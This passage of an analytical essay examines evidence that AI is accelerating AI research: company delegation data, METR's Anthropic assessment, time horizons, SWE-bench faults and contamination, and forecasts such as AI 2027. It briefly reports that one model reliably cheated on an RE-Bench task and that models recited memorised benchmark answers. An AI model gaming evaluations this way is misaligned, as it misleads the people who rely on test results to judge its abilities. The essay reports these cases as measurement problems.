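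Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected this difference because people use AI partly for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, which tend to be worth less. Participants put the change in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time of the first trial. METR gives tentative reasons to suspect that the answers are too high, and the developers in that trial were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

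### OpenAI's records of delegated work

AI companies can also study how agents do on work their own staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had much more computing power than in 2025.

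OpenAI considers the success rate of agents on researchers' tasks more informative, but harder to measure. It used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether other agents did what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, which was also an estimate. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

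The classifier could only judge tasks for which it found evidence of the outcome, and OpenAI left the uncertain ones out of its graphs. If, for example, 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, leaving out the unclear ones would give a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Outcomes are probably unclear more often for work that is hard to check, so OpenAI's figures are likely to overrepresent work that is easy to check, though less than a benchmark does.

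A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covered work that agents completed without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success in March | Unassisted success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

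Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run a finished model for its users (inference and serving). A single success rate for "research tasks" averages over these differences.

Because of these differences, the average can rise even if agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and one task in five was monitoring, the overall success rate would be 36%. If researchers then learned what agents are good at and made half of the tasks monitoring, it would rise to 52%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, and it had also updated its method since the September report, so figures from the two reports aren't directly comparable.

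Delegation can also distort the trend in the other direction, because people hand over harder work as they come to trust agents, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before, though high-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but one three-hour task can be much harder than another. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks are fixed.

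### Google's code changes

Google DeepMind released its own figures in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. AI made the rest more or less alone.

Google's 88% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted finished code changes and OpenAI counted attempts at delegated tasks. An engineer who corrects one detail in a long piece of work counts as having steered it, just like one who rewrites most of it. Some engineers may also step in out of habit or because company rules require it, when the agent would have managed alone. The 88% is good evidence that people are still involved in nearly all of the work, but we can't infer much from it about how much of their time this takes.

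Google also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In late November, however, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed within weeks or they refer to different things.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

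Naam compared the 80% time horizons that benchmarks imply with those from OpenAI and Google data. For the benchmark estimates, he converted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, into a horizon on METR's scale. The company data came from OpenAI's November report and the document that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. With the benchmark estimates matched to the models in the company data, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

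Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which use a different benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios use the same internal horizons, they imply a benchmark horizon of 6 to 7 hours.

The smaller ratios are easier to defend. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November. An 80% horizon is usually about a fifth as long, so the longest would be between 5 and 6 hours, close to the estimates behind the ratios of 33 and 41. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September would have been far longer than those measurements suggest for any public model.

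OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. Take three hours as a typical length for the shorter group of tasks and six hours for the longer one, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October result of 17 minutes is not far from Naam's figure. But it comes from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter group, so a small error in either success rate can change the result considerably.

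The table also suggests that the choice of an 80% success rate matters a lot. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon is about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, while its 80% horizon is about a thirtieth of METR's, although METR's figure may come from a different model. The choice also affects the rate of growth. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is only moderately slower than METR's 3.6 months. Because they cover two groups of tasks and a changing mix of work, these numbers aren't enough to establish whether the gap is constant or growing.

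One possible reason for such a short 80% horizon is that some of the tasks were impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum to his post. A researcher may ask an agent to get an idea to work when it can't, or to fix a fault in a system the agent isn't allowed to open. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of the tasks given to the invented agent with a 4-hour horizon were impossible, it would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 48 minutes to 10, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 4 hours to 2 hours 40 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent, however capable, could have an 80% horizon.

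Someone who needs the work done may not care why the agent failed. An agent that can't tell an impossible task from a hard one wastes a researcher's time, while a good human colleague would often notice that the task was impossible and say so. But people also fail at some tasks, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace that colleague has to compare the two on the same tasks.

The human times may also not be comparable. OpenAI's are estimates, and if they assume a researcher who already knows the code, they are shorter than METR's newcomers would need for the same work. On five issues, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A difference that large would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7, so much of Naam's gap could come from how people measure task length.

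The conversion from ECI adds more uncertainty because it assumes that a model's overall benchmark score predicts its time horizon. That may be less true for models whose developers concentrated on particular skills. Naam also discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. He uses little Anthropic data because, he complains, the company has not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's records.

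### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about Anthropic's rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

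The estimate is only for well-specified tasks, and METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks and describes Anthropic as developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

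METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models that METR saw make that explanation much less plausible. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

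METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but readers have to trust its interpretation of them. METR received no payment from Anthropic, though it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company.

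METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it was much less sure how to divide the credit between AI and other factors. Those other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how to divide the credit.

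In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the 80% is too high. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas worth testing, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Counting that computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This is partly a question of definition, since Tadepalli says the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful. But a company that couldn't buy more would get a smaller speed-up from the same AI.

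### Why agents can fail often and still speed up research

An agent that needs help with a task has often done most of the work. Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks that would each take three hours, or 30 hours in total. The agent completes five without help. Three more succeed after the researcher spends 45 minutes on each, and the researcher has to do the last two from scratch. The researcher also spends time on every task explaining it and checking the result, and the overall saving depends mostly on how much:

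| Explaining and checking, per task | Researcher's total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 11.6 hours | 2.6 times |
| 1 hour | 18.3 hours | 1.6 times |
| 2 hours | 28.3 hours | 1.1 times |

The agent's unassisted success rate is 50% in every row. If explaining and checking took much more than two hours per task, the researcher would be better off without the agent. The developers in METR's first trial may have been in roughly this position.

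Researchers can also run several agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. An agent that fails while its user is busy with something else wastes mostly computing power. In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that respondents found the agents useful enough to outweigh the trouble caused by their failures.

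Agents also let people try things that nobody would have done by hand. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The usual comparison, in which a person does the same task with and without AI, leaves out this benefit. But counting every extra experiment as equally valuable would exaggerate it, because people presumably used to skip the less promising ones.

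Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. A company could therefore score well even if its agents rarely finished a long task without asking a question or needing correction. The estimate weights tasks by how long they take people, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

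These savings in researchers' time don't turn directly into faster progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that progress in the models was only about twice as fast. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the computers to run it.

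Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of progress to the speed-up in researchers' work that it would require. Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

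0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Cotra estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress and nine times as fast to triple it. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the current speed-up may have to be around tenfold. This is close to what the staff reported, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions. Tadepalli uses a similar formula that gives labour slightly more weight, and finds that labour must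 be about 5.3 times as productive to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If the company also had twice as much computing power for experiments as it otherwise would have, labour would need to be only 3 times as productive.

Kwa (2026) used the amount of code that Anthropic produces to estimate how much coding agents help. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa found that several standard economic models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, one of which is that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. The maintainers' complaints about needlessly long AI patches give some reason to doubt that assumption.

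OpenAI and METR also studied different companies and measured different things. OpenAI recorded how often agents finished whatever its researchers gave them. METR's public estimate comes from how quickly Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks, many of which are close to saturation. If benchmark scores exaggerate how fast models are improving at less well-defined work, a doubling in the scores' growth rate may also exaggerate how much that improvement has sped up. METR says the connection between its estimate and broader real-world capability is uncertain.

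Most of the speed-up at Anthropic so far appears to come from AI helping people rather than working alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Researchers interviewed at OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". When asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

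## When does a benchmark saturate, and how well has that been predicted?

OpenAI's published records of delegated work cover less than a year, so forecasters can't extrapolate far from them. Benchmarks have a longer history, and many forecasts start with an estimate of when AI systems will saturate one, as AI 2027 does with RE-Bench.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to law, has already saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

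### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

A typical benchmark has a few easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between. The score rises slowly while models can solve only the easiest tasks, then quickly as they reach the large group in the middle, and slowly again once only the hardest are left. Forecasters usually describe this with a logistic curve like the one METR uses for time horizons, but with the date in place of task length:

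score = C × σ(a + b × t)

Here t is the date, C is the ceiling, or highest reachable score, and a and b are fitted to past scores. The same equation can be written as

ln(score / (C − score)) = a + b × t

The fraction on the left divides the points models have gained by the points still available. Its logarithm rises by the same amount every month, so two past scores and a ceiling are enough to extend the curve.

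Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark is 50% in January and 70% in July, and the ceiling is 100%. The ratio of the score to the points remaining is 50/50 in January and 70/30 in July, so its natural logarithm rises from 0 to 0.85. At a score of 90%, the ratio is 90/10 and its logarithm is 2.20. If the logarithm keeps rising by 0.85 every six months, the score will reach 90% about 16 months after January.

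Suppose instead that 8% of the tasks are impossible, so the ceiling is 92%. The fraction is then 50/42 in January and 70/22 in July, and its logarithm rises from 0.17 to 1.16. At a score of 90%, only two points remain, so the fraction is 90/2 and its logarithm is 3.81. The curve reaches that score about 22 months after January.

| Months after January | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 92% |
|---|---|---|
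| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 70% | 70% |
| 12 | 84% | 82% |
| 18 | 93% | 88% |
| 24 | 97% | 91% |

After a year, the two curves are only two points apart, a difference that a change of scaffold could easily hide. Forecasters therefore can't learn the ceiling from the scores until models are close to it. No model will ever reach 90% if the ceiling is 89%, so forecasters have to estimate the ceiling by inspecting the tasks.

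The method also assumes that models improve at a steady pace. If a new training technique speeds up progress, a forecaster who fits the curve to older scores will predict saturation too late.

### From 2% to 97%

CodeSOTA's *SWE-bench*, a list of record scores, begins with 1.96% for Claude 2 in October 2023 and 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo in March 2024. Those two scores are from the original SWE-bench, since OpenAI didn't release SWE-bench Verified until August 2024. All scores below are from SWE-bench Verified.

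| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

The last two scores come from Vals AI, which uses the same simple scaffold for nearly all models. The earlier ones come mostly from the companies, whose scaffolds differ. Vals AI measured only 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, so part of the jump in June reflects the change of source. Vals AI's score can also be the higher one. DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* reports 96.0% for that model, a point less than Vals AI does. When Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the same models.

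Even on Vals AI's scaffold alone, progress in 2026 was much faster than a logistic curve would have predicted at the start of the year. OpenAI noted in February that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A logistic curve through those two scores, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 90% in about March 2027, and a lower ceiling would make that date later. Claude Fable 5 had passed 90% by June 2026.

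Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. The top seven models on it all scored between 95% and 97%. They differ much more in price. Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 10 cents and scored 96.4%.

### Faulty tests, remembered answers and tuning

By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

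Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details a correct solution doesn't need. In one, a user wants the code checker pylint to include Python's type hints in the diagrams it draws. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests checked for fixes that the task didn't describe. In one example, the maintainers of sympy had fixed three faults in one pull request, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

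OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a maintainer would have done. Opus 5 may also have seen the answers in training (contamination).

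OpenAI found contamination in models from three companies. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced some fixes or issue descriptions from memory. In one case, given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so we can't tell from its report how much contamination raised any model's score.

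A model can also benefit without having memorised a fix. One Django task requires an edit_only parameter that is not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django's later history would have the same advantage, but neither would have it when writing a feature that doesn't exist yet.

There is also evidence that memorisation doesn't explain the recent gains. *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic filtered out SWE-bench tasks that models might have memorised. The new model's improvement remained however strict the filter was. The filter may miss some memorised answers, but if memorisation were the main cause, the improvement should have shrunk sharply under the strictest settings.

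Companies also tune their models for the benchmark, which raises scores even if no task has leaked. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score. This tuning may make models better at fixing small Python bugs. But forecasters use the score to estimate general programming skill, and it becomes less representative of that skill if companies work harder on this kind of task than on others.

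### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then checked them in two ways. AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Experienced engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and no longer recommends it.

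Some faults, such as overly strict tests and vague or misleading task descriptions, lower scores. But OpenAI also found tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. A forecaster therefore can't calculate the ceiling of a benchmark like this by subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100%.

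OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the way both benchmarks use pull requests. Maintainers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to make them fair to someone who solves the problem differently. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. It adds that stronger models make it much easier to audit benchmarks for faults.

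### How good were the predictions?

In a survey at the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
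| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The o3 results came out while the survey was open and raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Some respondents answered before the organisers updated the figures.

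These are good forecasts, considering how much the scores rose in a year. The largest miss was on Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suspects that some judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others considered what companies would choose to report, and expected them to avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking abilities would attract scrutiny.

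On SWE-bench Verified, respondents had sensible reasons for expecting a higher score. They pointed out that reasoning models suit this kind of task, that companies tune for it, and that scores often rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI agreed and was puzzled that the result was so low. It doubted that faulty tasks had stopped scores at about 80%, since the many models in its own runs had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. Scores from 2026 support that view, and the forecast of 88% was about four to six months early.

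In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on older benchmarks by fitting each one to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Predicting a model's score directly from its release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they first predicted the model's Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer its answers to those of other models, and then converted the rating into a score with a logistic curve. One advantage of predicting Elo ratings first is that they have no ceiling.

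The forecast for SWE-bench Verified assumed a ceiling of 100% and predicted a score of 87% for January 2026, which was about six points too high. It predicted that the best systems would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Public models passed 90% between April and June, so the central estimate was at most about three months early.

Their forecast for simple scaffolds was much worse. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own basic scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. They expected a large difference to persist, with models on basic scaffolds reaching only 54% by January 2026. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% with Vals AI's scaffold, which gives a model only a command line. The two basic scaffolds aren't identical, but models could clearly do much of what had previously required elaborate software.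 Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for reasoning models and might be too conservative. Their 66% forecast for Cybench was also too low.

AI 2027 predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), one of the scenario's co-authors explained that mid-2025 meant the end of August. The best score by then was about 75%, and models didn't reach 85% until sometime between February and April 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's creators, calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

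How far progress fell short of the prediction depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project starts from 72%, which makes the predicted gain 13 points and the actual gain 2.5, about a fifth as much. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts the best score when AI 2027 came out at about 64%, so the actual gain was about 11 points, roughly half of the predicted 21. People can disagree about the best score on a given day because companies announce some scores long before anyone can use the model, and some scores come from agents that make several attempts.

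The AI Futures Project estimates that, across all of AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group originally published, but that curve contained an error.

### What saturation does to a measurement

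Near the ceiling, a small difference in score represents a large difference in ability. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 95% to 97% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 63%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the first gain is 10 tasks and the second is 65, so invalid tasks matter most when scores are high.

Time horizons have no ceiling, so saturation instead widens their error bars as models begin to solve the longest tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need shorter tasks that it mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Without enough failures, they can show that the horizon is at least a certain length but not how much longer it is.

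METR ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in the set used for that model. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

With only 19 tasks, agents with very different horizons can get similar scores, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each task takes a person 16 hours, and that success falls with task length as steeply as it does for the invented agent with a 4-hour horizon. An agent with a 30-hour horizon would then succeed on 63% of the tasks, or about 12, and one with a 60-hour horizon on 76%, or about 14. Doubling the horizon adds only two or three successes, and a slightly different choice of tasks could change the count by as much. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task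 could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Measurements this noisy can mislead careful forecasters. In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. After the Claude Opus 4.6 result, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, much closer to her first forecast. Their result doesn't settle which forecast was right, because they used new and harder tasks and tested only public models. Cotra had also doubted that METR could measure horizons through the end of the year.

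### The cost of harder tasks

Longer tasks would narrow the error bars, but people have to do them first. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000 and take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Failed attempts and task design would add to both totals. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

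Horizons are growing about tenfold a year, so a team that spends a year building a benchmark has to include tasks ten times as long as those that challenge the best models when it starts. Estimating how long tasks take people instead of timing them, as METR did for most of its new set, saves time and money but makes the horizons less reliable.

Cotra suspects that very long tasks may be less useful for measurement than their length suggests. Writing a simple browser game in a day involves many small, interdependent decisions, so the work is hard to share, but a project that takes months can usually be split between people. If most such projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably handles 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, and a longer time horizon would mean little.

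She doesn't expect this to work completely, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without knowing the whole plan might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. That would distinguish projects that are long only because they involve a lot of work from projects that adding people can't speed up, but timing whole teams would presumably cost even more.

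### What a saturation date can tell us about usefulness

Saturation of SWE-bench Verified reflects better programming. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5 solved 26% of the tasks that developers had estimated would take one to four hours, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. Contamination and tuning may account for some of the rise, but cheap models now fix most well-described bugs of this kind in popular Python projects, which is useful for a company with many similar bugs to know.

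The date of saturation is less informative, because it depends on which tasks the designers chose and how many of them are faulty. Models can still differ after they saturate a benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 93.4% on SWE-bench Verified, within four points of Claude Opus 5, but on FrontierCode 2.0 it was almost 28 points behind the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Saturation also does not mean that maintainers would merge the code, since they rejected about half of the passing patches in METR's study.

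In 2025, SWE-bench Verified scores were lower than forecast, while AI companies' revenue, a rough measure of usefulness, was higher. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts the result at $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only about $19 billion. The AI 2027 scenario also overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

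Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since it includes chatbots and many other uses besides programming, and customers may pay for tools that don't help. But people were spending far more on AI than these forecasters had expected, even though the best coding score was seven points below their forecast.

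## How do forecasters get from a saturated benchmark to AI that can do the whole job?

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can match the best human experts on day-long tasks with clear instructions and a scoring script. Engineers at AI companies also work on projects that last for months, in code written by many other people, often with no measure of how well they are doing. In *Timelines Forecast*, published in April 2025 with the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long AI would take to get from saturating RE-Bench to doing the whole job. They called their main method "benchmarks and gaps", and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used it to make their own estimates.

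The forecasters first predict when AI will saturate RE-Bench. They then list what such a system would still lack, estimate how many months of progress each item represents, and add up the months.

The forecast ends when an AI company has a superhuman coder. Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the AI to be good at deciding which experiments are worth running, though Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at that as a median researcher at a leading company.

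### Saturating RE-Bench

Lifland and Jurkovic count RE-Bench as saturated at an average score of 1.5, where 1 is the score of the designers' reference solution. That beats about 95% of the human attempts and is roughly what they think the best human would achieve in eight hours. METR's estimates of the highest reachable scores average 1.67, so 1.5 should be possible.

The forecasters left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks, one because a model could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Their rules let an agent make several attempts and keep the highest-scoring one, as long as this costs no more than paying a person to do the task.

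The best score at the time was about 0.6. A logistic curve with a ceiling of around 2.0 reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. The forecasters took this curve into account when choosing their own 80% intervals for the date of saturation. Jurkovic's interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic thought AI at this level would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

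### What such an AI would still lack

The RE-Bench paper describes four main differences between its tasks and real AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic started from these and added specialised skills, cost and speed. For each of these gaps, they described a milestone that would show AI had crossed it. Each milestone includes the earlier ones, so AI has to cross the gaps in order.

The forecasters measured the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace, which includes that year's growth in computing power. AI would cross a six-month gap in six months if it kept improving as fast as it did in 2024. The table gives an example of each gap and the median estimates.

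| Gap | Example of what the AI has to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Build a tool for tracking experiments, which would take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | Change 20,000 lines of a training system whose files contain over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied feedback | Make that system easier to use, given a vague description and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
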